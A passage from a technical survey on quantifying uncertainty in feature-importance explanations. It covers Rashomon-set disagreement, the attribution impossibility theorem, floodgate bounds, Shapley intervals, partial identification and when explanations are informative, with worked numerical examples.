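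Varying the starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap, about as low as varying everything. Changing the data order or dropout pattern left the maps more alike. This pattern was clear on the tabular data and held broadly for all four attribution methods tested, including plain gradients and integrated gradients. An ensemble that reuses the same starting weights would therefore tend to understate the disagreement.

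The differences were smaller for images, where the overlap also hardly changed with the tolerance. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features from any starting point. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely when the top 10% contains about 307 values, as in CIFAR-10. But two random maps share on average about 10% of their top 10% however many features there are, so having more features does not raise the overlap expected by chance. The tabular and image tests used different architectures, so the experiment cannot separate the possible causes.

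Larger sets of good networks did not necessarily disagree more. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, but these disagreed most in both predictions and attributions. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two good networks predicted different classes, although accuracies within a group typically varied by less than half a percentage point.

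Overlap also differs from an attribution interval. It does not show a feature's sign, and an average over pairs of networks can hide one network with a very unusual map. Apicella and colleagues state that their 100 networks do not approximate the full Rashomon set, because other training procedures could produce other good networks.

### The attribution impossibility

Disagreement between good models limits what any single ranking can achieve. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the mean absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

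- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of features j and k, one model gives j the higher attribution and another gives it to k. A complete ranking must place one of them first, say j. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must place k first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

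The theorem covers any type of model, including neural networks, provided such conflicting models exist. They must exist if two features play interchangeable roles in the population and the model class has no built-in preference between them. Swapping the two inputs in any model that ranks j first then gives an equally good model that ranks k first. In the near-copy example, this swap turns the weights (0.6, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.6). The five networks of Laberge and colleagues also include a conflicting pair, although their rankings are for one prediction rather than overall importance.

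Models that predict about equally well can agree on a feature ranking even when the features are correlated. Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise, and x1 and a second feature x2 both have variance 1. If their correlation is 0.99, a linear model can rank x2 as high as x1 while raising the mean squared error by only 0.005. If the correlation is 0.5, doing so raises the error by at least 0.25. When the error tolerance is below 0.25 in this second case, every good linear model ranks x1 first, and a single ranking can be faithful to all of them.

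Caraker and colleagues found that gradient-boosted trees gave unstable feature rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets. They also predict that, under idealised assumptions, the favoured feature in a group with correlation ρ gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the others, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their experiments at that correlation, the favoured feature appeared in only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on the depth of the trees. The theorem does not depend on this formula.

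### Can intervals and partial orders avoid it?

Giving up completeness is not enough to restore consistency under Caraker and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, although they write that accepting ties or partial orders does so. If one model gives feature j the higher attribution and another gives it to feature k, a stable ranking faithful to both would have to place each feature above the other. Leaving the pair undecided is faithful to neither model, because the definition requires an order whenever two attributions differ.

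A partial order avoids the conflict if "faithful" means only that the ranking never contradicts a good model. The consensus order of Laberge and colleagues meets this weaker condition and is the same whichever good model one trains. Among the features whose sign is undisputed, it also ranks as many pairs as possible, because ranking any other pair would contradict at least one good model. An empty ranking also meets the condition, so a ranking that meets it is useful only if it still ranks some pairs.

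Intervals avoid the conflict in a similar way. A range over the Rashomon set contains every good model's attribution and does not change with the model. When two features' intervals overlap, their order remains undetermined unless a joint test settles it. Caraker and colleagues claim that every method produces either complete but unstable rankings or stable averages with ties, but their proof explicitly excludes methods that return confidence intervals or sets.

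They test one interval method, which ranks two features only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. They compare it with their own method, DASH, which averages the absolute SHAP values of separately trained models. For artificial data, the table gives the share of rankings within a correlated group that flipped between repetitions.

| Correlation | One model | DASH, 25 models | Confidence intervals |
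|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 16.4% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 18.7% | 3.7% | 3.1% |

The interval method was the most stable, but it ranked only about 55% of the pairs, while the other two ranked all of them. Some of its rankings still flipped, because confidence intervals estimated from a sample can separate by chance.

Without an outer bound for neural networks, a partial order of features is less reliable. An order based on sampled networks agrees with every network in the sample, but the next good network may reverse part of it. If 2% of training runs reverse the order of two features, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 independently trained networks will show the reversal. Even a much larger sample would cover only the networks that this training procedure can produce.

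## Confidence bounds on a feature's importance in the population

The amount a feature could improve the best possible prediction is a single number that depends only on the population, even if good models disagree about the feature. *Floodgate* (Zhang and Janson, 2020) computes a lower confidence bound on this number. The method can use a neural network, but the bound is on the feature's importance for predicting the outcome rather than its importance to the network, and it stays valid even if the network predicts badly.

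### The importance measure

Let Y be the outcome, X the feature of interest and Z all the other features. Zhang and Janson define the importance I of X by

I² = (lowest possible mean squared error without X) − (lowest possible mean squared error with X).

I has the same units as the outcome. It is zero if X adds nothing to the best prediction from Z, and positive if X improves that prediction in any way, including through nonlinear effects and interactions.

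Features that can replace one another get low scores individually. For the two near copies with a correlation of 0.99, I² is 0.005 for each feature but 0.995 for the pair. Floodgate can treat such a pair as a single X.

### Computing the lower bound

The method works as follows:

1. Split the data in half and train a network on one half to predict Y from X and Z.
2. For each case in the other half, redraw X many times from its distribution given that case's Z, and record the network's outputs.
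3. Let D be the network's output for the real X minus its average output over the redraws, and let V be the variance of the outputs over the redraws.
4. Compute R = Y × D for each case, then average R and V over all n cases in this half.
5. Report the lower bound

L = max(0, R̄/√V̄ − z·s/√n).

Here R̄ and V̄ are the averages, s is an estimate of the ratio's variability per case, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. In large samples, L exceeds I at most about 5% of the time.

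D is the part of the prediction that comes from X alone, since the redraws keep Z fixed. If D tends to be high when Y is high, X must carry information about Y that Z lacks. Dividing by √V̄ removes the scale of the network's outputs, so doubling them all would not change the bound.

### What a poor network costs

As the sample grows, the ratio R̄/√V̄ approaches I × r, where r is the correlation between the network's D and the D of the best possible predictor. No correlation exceeds 1, so the limit is never above I. A poor network lowers r, which loosens the bound without making it false.

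For example, suppose X is standard normal and independent of Z, and Y equals X plus standard normal noise. The lowest possible mean squared error is 2 without X and 1 with X, so I = 1. The table shows the bound for four networks when R̄, V̄ and s equal their expected values.

| How the network's output depends on X | Limit of the ratio | Bound, n = 100 | Bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
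| max(0, X) | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| −X | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the best network, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the gap between the bound and the true importance tenfold, from 0.28 to 0.03. The second network responds to X only when X is positive, so its bound can never get closer than 0.14 to the true importance, however large the sample. The last two networks give a bound of 0, which is true but uninformative, because a bound of 0 doesn't show that a feature is unimportant.

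The theorem covers any network trained on separate data, but Zhang and Janson's simulations used linear models, additive models and random forests. In one simulation, the outcome was a sine wave of X plus noise, with I fixed at 0.5. Higher-frequency waves were harder to learn and loosened the bound. Floodgate's lower bound was still consistently higher than that of an earlier method, which estimates the prediction error with and without X separately and takes the difference.

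Splitting the data equally was close to the best choice in most simulations. For linear outcomes, ridge regression gave tighter bounds than the lasso, although both are linear models. The lasso sets many coefficients to zero, and a feature with a zero coefficient always gets a bound of zero.

### Why the feature's distribution must be known

The redraws in step 2 require the distribution of X given Z, and an error in that distribution can make the bound false. Suppose Y equals x2 plus noise, and the network outputs x1, which has a correlation of 0.99 with x2 but no effect of its own. The importance of x1 is then zero. If an analyst wrongly treats x1 as independent of x2, the redraws average zero and D equals x1 itself. R then averages 0.99, and the lower bound approaches 0.99 as the sample grows. With the correct distribution, D is x1 − 0.99·x2 and R averages zero.

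Experimenters who assign X at random know its distribution. In genetics, researchers have good statistical models of how neighbouring variants vary together. In other fields, researchers can estimate the distribution from a large set of cases whose outcomes are unknown. When Zhang and Janson estimated it from the same data they used for the bound, coverage stayed high and dropped slightly only when the estimate used very few cases.

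When the network is poor, the ratio's limit lies well below I, so a small error in this distribution may not push it above I. This margin disappears when the true importance is zero, which is also when a positive bound would be most misleading.

An extension of floodgate needs only the general form of the distribution, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on Z with unknown coefficients. It processes the data in batches and redraws X while preserving certain totals within each batch, so the unknown coefficients cancel out. In a simulation with 50 features and batches of 300 cases, the bounds were nearly as tight as when the distribution was fully known.

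Zhang and Janson applied floodgate to genetic data from the UK Biobank, using a lasso model to predict platelet counts. An earlier analysis had identified blocks of variants on chromosome 12 related to platelet count but had not measured how strongly they were related. The lower bounds differed widely between blocks, so they can help researchers decide which to study first. A user who reports only the highest bounds loses the 95% guarantee, because these are more likely to be overestimates. Choosing the features with the training half of the data avoids this problem.

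### Why there is no matching upper bound

Zhang and Janson prove that no useful upper bound exists without assumptions about how Y depends on the features. In large samples, any valid upper bound on I² must usually exceed the true value by at least the variance of the noise. In the example above, the true value and the noise variance are both 1, so the upper bound would have to be at least 2, which is useless because 2 is the whole variance of Y.

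No finite sample can distinguish noise from a sufficiently irregular function. Apparent noise might depend on the tenth decimal place of X, for instance, which would make X much more important than it seems. The lower bound doesn't have this problem, because undiscovered patterns can only make X more important.

### Floodgate for classification

Squared error makes little sense for outcomes such as "cat", "dog" and "horse". *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (Wang, Janson and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how much X changes the class probabilities once Z is known. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities, averaged over the population and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

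To estimate it, they train a classifier to tell real cases from copies in which they have redrawn X given Z. If X has no effect on Y beyond what Z explains, the copies follow the same distribution as the real cases, so no classifier can do better than chance. Accuracy above chance is therefore evidence that X is important, and a better classifier could only reveal more importance. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 45% of real cases and wrongly accepts 45% of copies. Apart from sampling error, the average total variation distance is then at least 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.1, which rescales to 0.2 for an outcome with two classes.

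Wang and colleagues tested this on 7,190 choices between two hypothetical US presidential candidates, using a regression model with interactions. The experimenters had drawn the candidates' attributes at random, so the distribution of party affiliation was known. The importance of party affiliation was about 0.1, with a lower bound of about 0.08. Half of the pairs shared a party and about 27% of respondents were independents, so the importance would be only 0.365 even if everyone else always chose their own party when they could.

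An informative upper bound is impossible here too. Wang and colleagues prove that, in some cases where X and Y are unrelated, a method with 95% coverage must report an upper bound of 1, the maximum, at least 95% of the time.

### Two-sided intervals for average SHAP values

A two-sided interval therefore requires an assumption about how well a model can learn the outcome. Whitehouse and colleagues make such an assumption for their intervals around mean squared and mean absolute SHAP values. The parts they fit include a model of the outcome, estimates of the SHAP values, and weights for correcting the errors in both.

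For the mean squared SHAP value, their n^(−1/4) condition requires the error in the SHAP estimates to fall by more than a factor of 3.2 when the data grow a hundredfold. Without the corrections, it would have to fall by more than a factor of 10, which even a correctly specified linear regression does not achieve. The product of the errors in the outcome model and its correction weights must shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so accurate weights can make up for a network whose error falls slowly.

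The requirement is stricter for the mean absolute SHAP value, which is estimated using a smooth approximation to the absolute value. The closer the approximation, the more sharply it bends at zero and the more it magnifies errors in the SHAP estimates. If the SHAP values have a bounded density near zero, the error in those estimates has to shrink faster than n^(−3/8), or by more than a factor of 5.6 for a hundredfold increase in data. No single dataset can confirm that a network meets such a requirement, because it concerns how fast the error shrinks as the data grow.

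The theory also fails for a feature with no importance. Its true SHAP values are all zero, so the estimate's error and the estimated standard error both shrink faster than usual, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. Whitehouse and colleagues solve this by never letting the variance estimate fall below a fixed positive number. (Their formula takes the smaller of the variance estimate and this number, but the argument requires the larger.) Intervals for irrelevant features are then wider than necessary, and nearly all of them contain zero.

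### Intervals for conditional Shapley importance

Those intervals are for SHAP values with the marginal value function. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) uses the conditional value function instead. It estimates how important each feature is to a prediction function, such as a trained network. Gnasso measures how much of the variance of the predictions each coalition of features explains, then uses Shapley's weights to split the total variance among all features.

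This measure can differ sharply from the others. Suppose the prediction is 2·x1 + x3, where all features have variance 1, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, and x3 is independent of both. If the prediction function is also the true average outcome, the three measures are as follows.

| Feature | Floodgate, I² | Mean squared SHAP value | Conditional Shapley importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.44 | 4 | 2.72 |
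| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction doesn't use x2, but x2 alone explains 2.56 of the variance that comes from x1, or 64% of it. x2 explains nothing more once x1 is known, so averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives x2 an importance of 1.28. An interval for x2 that excludes zero is therefore correct under the conditional definition and wrong under the other two.

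Gnasso fits a copula, a model of how the features depend on each other, and uses it to draw the replacement values. It splits the draws into two independent groups and multiplies their differences, because averaging a limited number of draws and squaring the difference would give too high a result. If the true difference is 1 and the average of the draws has a variance of 0.25, the squared difference is 1.25 on average, while the product is 1 on average. The interval is the mean over all cases plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

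The error in the copula must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and so must the error in the prediction function if that function is estimated from data. The theorem also excludes features of zero importance, for the same reason as before. In simulations with a linear prediction function, five independent features and 500 cases, the 95% intervals still covered the true value 91% to 96% of the time, including for two irrelevant features. Randomly sampling coalitions and replacement values probably helped by keeping the standard errors of the irrelevant features above zero. The intervals' average width was 1.10 for a feature with an importance of 4, 0.47 for an importance of 1, and 0.08 for an importance of zero.

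Coverage fell when x1 and x2 were correlated.

| Correlation | Coverage for x1 | Coverage for x2 | Width for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% | 1.17 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% | 1.15 |

With 60 repetitions per row, differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but the values in the last row are too low for that. The interval width hardly changes, so a user could not tell from the intervals that coverage had dropped. More data did not restore coverage at a correlation of 0.9. Gnasso recommends treating features this correlated as a group or estimating the standard error with a bootstrap. Coverage also fell, to 80% for x1 and 88% for x2, when the copula had the wrong form.

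Gnasso analysed California Housing with boosted decision trees and found all eight features significant. Latitude and longitude had nearly equal importance, with standard errors of about 6% and 4% respectively. But the two are closely related in California, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

### Where a new input's Shapley value will fall

A confidence interval for an average describes the population as a whole. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, by Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), gives an interval for a feature's Shapley value on one new input. They train a model on half of the data, compute the feature's Shapley value for every input in the other half, and report the range that holds about the middle 95% of the results. By the same counting argument as for posterior draws, a suitably chosen range contains the new input's value with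 a probability of at least 95%. This holds at any sample size, provided the new input comes from the same population. The method is a form of conformal inference, as is the method of Marx et al. for the attributions of an unknown optimal model.

The conformal interval reflects real differences between inputs, so more data need not narrow it. Suppose a feature's SHAP values are computed exactly and have a standard normal distribution across the population. The conformal interval then approaches −1.96 to 1.96 as the data grow. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80, and its confidence interval narrows from about ±0.12 with 100 inputs to ±0.012 with 10,000.

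Watson and colleagues use Shapley values that explain how uncertain a prediction is, but their argument also works for ordinary SHAP values. In a simulation with boosted trees, their intervals had the intended 90% coverage for every feature. Anyone with the trained model can compute a new input's Shapley value directly, so the interval is more useful as a summary of how the feature behaves across inputs. A narrow interval close to zero means that the feature rarely matters to this model. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out that this kind of inference leaves out the uncertainty of the trained model itself.

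The interval is also the same for every input, and coverage may be much lower than 95% for some kinds of input and higher for others. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, let the endpoints vary with the input. They measure how much each whole source of data, such as a brain scan or a blood test, reduces the prediction error. This depends on the true outcome, which is unknown for a new input, so here the Shapley value has to be predicted. They fit flexible curves to the lower and upper quantiles of the Shapley values on held-out data, then read off both curves at the new input.

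They tested this on MNIST by dividing each image into nine patches and training a small convolutional network for each combination of patches. The central patch had the highest average importance. When the method could choose only one patch per image, it chose the central one most often but picked others for a substantial share of images. This test measured how accurately the chosen patches predicted the digit, not how often the intervals contained the true Shapley values. The theoretical coverage guarantee applies to averages over groups of inputs that the fitted curves can represent, minus an error caused by smoothing the curves. It does not ensure 95% coverage for each image.

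## Bounds when a relevant variable was never measured

A larger sample narrows a confidence interval by reducing sampling error, but it does not supply a variable that was never measured, such as income when loan applicants were not asked about it. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data of the available kind are consistent with more than one value. An interval for such a quantity has a minimum width, which only better data or stronger assumptions can reduce.

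### Worst-case bounds

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, illustrates the problem with an example the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1989. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and want to know what share will have a home six months later. By then, they can locate only some of the sample.

Suppose they locate 80% of the people, and 30% of those have a home. That is 24% of the whole sample. If none of the missing people have a home, the overall share is 24%, and if all of them do, it is 44%. In general, if p is the share of outcomes observed, m is their average, and every outcome lies between a and b, then

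p·m + (1 − p)·a ≤ population average ≤ p·m + (1 − p)·b.

This bound is tight, because the data rule out neither extreme. Its width is the share of missing outcomes times the range of possible outcomes, which here is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the outcomes have no known limits, their average has no known limits either.

A larger sample reduces only the sampling error at the two ends. The table adds a 95% margin to each end.

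| People in the sample | Interval for the share with a home |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 to 0.45 |
| unlimited | 0.24 to 0.44 |

In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) found such a limit when they trained a neural network to compute bounds on causal quantities from data on two yes-or-no variables. The average width of the bounds fell only from 0.70 with 10 observations to 0.63 with 400. With an older, slower method, it fell from 0.92 to the same 0.63, which suggests that sampling error caused little of the remaining width.

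### Replacing missing data with assumptions

The usual way to get a single number is to assume that outcomes are missing at random, which here means the people who were not found are as likely to have a home as those who were. The answer is then 30%. A weaker assumption, that the missing people are at most as likely to have a home, gives an interval from 24% to 30%. Neither assumption can be tested with the data. People may be hard to find because they have moved into a home elsewhere or are still on the street.

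Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In his example, three clinicians have worst-case intervals of [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1] for their patients' chance of survival. If all three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. This range is much narrower than any of the original intervals, but it can be wrong if one clinician treats sicker patients.

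Many researchers find worst-case bounds too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician William Cochran considered them for surveys with missing answers and abandoned them for this reason. For the average effect of a treatment on an outcome between 0 and 1, the interval is always 1 wide, half the width of the range known before seeing any data. It always contains zero, because each person's unseen outcome under the other treatment could equal the outcome they had.

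Manski argues that researchers who want the public to trust what they know should also say what they don't know. Such an interval leaves open whether a treatment works, but it makes clear that any firmer answer from the same data depends on an assumption.

### Importance when a variable is hidden

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to feature importance. Its method, UNIVERSE, bounds a feature's importance to the true relation between the outcome and all relevant variables, including unmeasured ones. The paper measures importance with a version of Fisher and colleagues' model reliance that subtracts the loss before swapping from the loss after it, instead of taking their ratio.

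An example from the paper shows how a hidden variable can make an important feature look useless. The features x1, x2 and x3 and a hidden variable u are independent coin flips. If u is 0, the outcome is 1 when x1 and x2 differ. If u is 1, the outcome is 1 when x1 and x3 differ. Without u, no model can be right more than 75% of the time. A model can reach 75% using only x1 and x2, or only x1 and x3, so dropping either x2 or x3 costs no accuracy. But someone who knew u could predict every outcome, and replacing x2 with a random value would then raise the error rate from 0 to 25%, so the true importance of x2 is 0.25.

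UNIVERSE treats the true relation as a collection of submodels, one for each value of the hidden variable. The example has two: "x1 and x2 differ" and "x1 and x3 differ". Nobody can tell from the observed data which submodels are the true ones, but they must be among the models whose loss is below a high enough limit. The method works as follows:

1. The user chooses a limit, ε_unobs, on the loss of every submodel when applied to the whole population, including people with other values of the hidden variable.
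2. The program raises this limit to allow for sampling error and for any penalty on complex models.
3. It finds all models in the class whose loss on the data is within the raised limit. This is a widened Rashomon set.
4. It finds the feature's lowest and highest importance among these models.
5. It extends the interval at both ends by a margin for sampling error in the importance, and by a second parameter, τ, which the user also chooses.

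The parameter τ limits how much a variable's importance to a submodel can differ between the people the submodel describes and everyone else. The submodel "x1 and x2 differ" is always right when u is 0, and swapping x2 raises its error rate to 50%. When u is 1, it is right only half the time, and swapping x2 doesn't change its error rate. The importance of x2 is therefore 0.5 in one group and 0 in the other, so τ must be at least 0.5.

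In this example, the correct ε_unobs is 0.25. Sixteen models meet this limit, and the importance of x2 among them ranges from 0 to 0.25. Extending this range by τ at both ends gives an interval from −0.5 to 0.75. The interval contains the true value, but it can't establish that x2 matters, even with unlimited data and the correct parameters. Part of the width comes from a simplification. The paper's proof would allow multiplying τ by the share of people outside the submodel's group, which is one half here. This would narrow the interval to between −0.25 and 0.5, but users rarely know this share.

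More data reduce only the margins for sampling error, not ε_unobs or τ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the limit in step 2 rises by √(ln(C/δ)/(2n)), where C is the number of models in the Rashomon set, δ the allowed probability of missing one, and n the sample size. With C = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this margin is 0.021 for 10,000 cases and 0.002 for a million.

### How the results depend on the user's choices

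Donnelly and colleagues have practitioners supply both parameters, since both depend on a variable that is not in the data. A practitioner who sets a low ε_unobs believes that the data already contain most of the relevant information. ε_unobs can't be lower than the loss of the best model in the class.

They tested the method on four real datasets. They split each dataset in half, fitted a different decision tree to each half, replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions, and hid which half each case came from. On all four datasets, the intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target. In one version of the COMPAS test, leaving out τ lowered this rate to 76%, even with 500,000 cases.

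These tests used the true values of ε_unobs and τ, which no real user would know. They therefore support the theorem but don't show whether people can choose good values.

The width also depends on the assumed model class. Random forests, which are more flexible than small trees, gave wider intervals that usually reached the target without τ. Donnelly and colleagues compare the model class to a prior, because someone who is confident that a small tree can describe the truth gets a narrower interval.

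They also applied UNIVERSE to credit data from the company FICO, where the strongest predictor of repayment is a risk score that banks often have to buy. The score was important to every nearly optimal tree. But the data lack features such as income, so Donnelly and colleagues raised ε_unobs to see when the lower bound on the score's importance reached zero. The best tree had an error rate of 29%. At an error limit of 32%, with τ set to zero, some trees within the limit did not use the score. With a larger τ, the bound reached zero sooner.

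The calculation supports a weaker claim than Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that other features "could easily replace" the score. A lower bound of zero means that the data and the assumptions no longer rule out zero importance, but the true importance could still be high. The analysis also doesn't identify a feature that could replace the score.

UNIVERSE needs the complete Rashomon set, or at least a range that contains the importance values from every model in the set. Neither is available for neural networks, and Donnelly and colleagues leave that case to future work.

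### The same data, two different answers

Sometimes the missing information is something nobody could have measured, such as what a person would have earned if they had been born a different race. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, define an importance measure that depends on such unseen outcomes. The idea comes from twin studies. Imagine a twin of each person for whom one variable W is drawn again at random, while all other independent influences stay the same. The counterfactual explainability of W is

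variance of (Y − Y′) / (2 × variance of Y),

where Y is the person's outcome and Y′ the twin's. It is 0 if W has no effect on anyone and 1 if W, alone or combined with other influences, accounts for all the variation.

One of their examples shows why data can't determine this quantity. W is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the population has two equally common types of people. The table gives each type's outcome for both values of W in two possible worlds.

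| World | Type | Outcome if W = −1 | Outcome if W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | −2 | 0 |
| A | second | 0 | 2 |
| B | first | 0 | 0 |
| B | second | −2 | 2 |

In both worlds, people with W = −1 have outcomes of −2 and 0 equally often, and people with W = 1 have outcomes of 0 and 2 equally often, so the observable data are identical. But the explainability of W is 1/2 in world A and 1 in world B, because changing W shifts everyone's outcome by 2 in world A, while in world B it shifts half the people's outcomes by 4 and leaves the rest unchanged.

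World A satisfies comonotonicity, or rank preservation, which is the assumption that changing a variable may raise or lower people's outcomes but never reverses their order. If Ann would earn more than Beth when both have W = −1, she would earn at least as much as Beth when both have W = 1. World B violates this, because the second type does worse than the first when W is −1 and better when W is 1. If ranks never change, someone at the 70th percentile of one group would also be at the 70th percentile of the other, so the observed distributions determine every unseen outcome.

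### Race and income

Gao and Zhao used US data to study how sex, race and education explain differences in log income. The table gives their results for people aged 25 to 30.

| Variable | With comonotonicity | Without comonotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.0092 | 0.0092 to 0.9669 |
| Sex | 0.0295 | 0.0295 to 0.9734 |
| Education | 0.0539 | 0.0539 to 0.9439 |

Both columns use the same people and incomes, so the single value of 0.0092 for race looks far more precise than the interval only because of the assumption that everyone keeps their rank. Keeping ranks makes the unseen outcomes as similar as possible to the observed ones, which in this analysis always gives the lowest value in the interval. Gao and Zhao's finding that race explains "little to none" of the variation in income therefore depends on this assumption.

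Comonotonicity is hard to believe here. If some employers discriminated and others did not, for example, a change of race would affect some people's pay much more than others' and could reverse the order of their incomes, which would violate the assumption. Gao and Zhao acknowledge that it may not hold in applications. Income data cannot test it directly, because nobody's income can be observed under two races.

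The upper end of the interval is even less plausible, because it would require people's ranks to be almost completely reversed. As an example of what lies between the two extremes, suppose two equally large groups have the same symmetric income distribution. If ρ is the correlation between what people earn and what they would earn in the other group, the explainability of group membership is (1 − ρ)/2.

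| Correlation ρ | Explainability |
|---|---|
| 1 (ranks never change) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 (ranks reverse) | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 gives an explainability of 0.05, about the same as the comonotone estimate for education. Someone who could defend a minimum correlation would get a useful interval, and readers could judge that assumption.

Gao and Zhao note that their upper bounds are generally not tight, so some of the width of their intervals comes from loose bounds rather than missing information. If the two groups in the simple case made up 85% and 15% of the population, redrawing a person's group at random would change it only 25.5% of the time, and the explainability could not exceed 0.51. A tighter calculation might therefore lower the upper end for race considerably, but the interval would probably still be wide.

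The wide intervals also rest on Gao and Zhao's assumptions that race and sex may affect education, that all three may affect income, and that no unmeasured variable affects more than one of these four. The last assumption could be wrong, since family wealth may affect both education and income. The single values also depend on the statistical model. With a simpler model of how incomes vary, the estimate for education was as low as a fifth of the main estimate in some age groups.

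The same problem can arise for a neural network, even though we can run it on altered inputs. If a network predicts income from education alone, we can compute its output exactly for any level of education. But the effect of race on its prediction depends on how much education each person would have had if they had been of another race, which we can't learn by running the network.

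## When a bound tells the reader something about the model

More data or computation can narrow an interval, but even an interval of zero width may reveal little about how a model behaves. Consider a network with one input, x, that computes |2x − 1|, which takes only two ReLUs. At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the exact SHAP value is 0 because the output is 1 at both points, so a program that bounds SHAP values would correctly return [0, 0]. Yet the output depends entirely on x, and lowering x from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output from 1 to 0.8.

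### Trivial, non-trivial and informative explanations

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they revised in November 2026, Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what a user can rule out after seeing an explanation. The user starts with some background knowledge, which the paper represents as a class of functions that contains the model f. This might be all decision trees of depth 3, or all differentiable functions. The user then learns the prediction at an input x₀, and finally the explanation. Two sets of functions describe what is still possible:

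- P contains every function in the class that has the same prediction as f at x₀.
- E contains every function in P that also has the same explanation as f at x₀.

An explanation is trivial if E equals P, and non-trivial if it rules out at least one function. For example, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but trivial.

Ruling out a few functions may tell the reader very little. A decision tree's output is flat except where the tree splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero rules out trees that split exactly there, which makes the explanation non-trivial. But moving such a split very slightly gives a tree that is still consistent with the explanation and almost certainly makes the same predictions on any dataset.

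The stronger definition therefore concerns predictions. Draw a random sample S of n inputs from the population. Each function produces a list of n outputs on S. Let P(S) and E(S) be the sets of lists that the functions in P and E can produce. The explanation is informative for samples of this size if

Pr[ E(S) ≠ P(S) ] > 0.

In other words, there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a combination of outputs that the prediction alone would allow. A method is fully uninformative for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and almost every input, this never happens at any sample size.

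Whether a bound is informative about the model depends on what the user already knows. Suppose the user knows only that f is a straight line with f(0.5) = 0.2. The gradient is then informative because it identifies which line through that point is f. If the user already knew that every line in the class had a slope of 1, the same gradient would add no information.

### Why a gradient needs a limit on curvature

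Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are fully uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. For any function g in P and any finite sample, almost certainly no sample point equals x₀, so a small enough ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can replace g with f inside this ball and join the two smoothly near its edge. The new function has f's gradient at x₀ and g's outputs on the whole sample. Since this works for every g, the gradient does not rule out any list of outputs.

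A limit on how steep the functions can be doesn't help. The wave sin(kx)/k has a height of 1/k, but its slope at zero is 1 for every k. With k = 1,000, adding the wave inside the ball changes no output by more than 0.001, yet it changes the gradient at x₀ by 1. But the wave's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, reaches 1,000. If the curvature also has a limit, the gradient can't change this abruptly. A positive gradient then guarantees that the output keeps rising for some distance, and a sample may include points within that distance.

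The paper does not state this theorem for neural networks, but the argument about replacing g inside a ball also works for ReLU networks of unlimited size. These can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, including one with a tiny dent around x₀. A network of fixed size has a limited number of linear pieces, so it may not be able to represent the dent. This limit gives little protection for a large network, which can have an enormous number of pieces.

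### SHAP values of deep and shallow trees

For deep decision trees, SHAP values restrict a model no more than a gradient does, even though they depend on outputs far from x₀. With the marginal value function, the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x₀. With two continuous features, these points form a horizontal and a vertical line through x₀, and a random sample almost certainly misses both.

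A tree of unlimited depth can therefore copy f on the two lines and put a tiny leaf with any output around each sample point. This may change the average output, but adjusting the tree in some unused region restores it. The new tree then has the same SHAP values as f, whatever outputs we choose for the sample.

A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. A large enough sample can force the tree to use all of them, which partly determines its average output. The SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average output, so the SHAP values and the prediction together also determine that average. Some lists of outputs are then incompatible with the explanation, so SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth.

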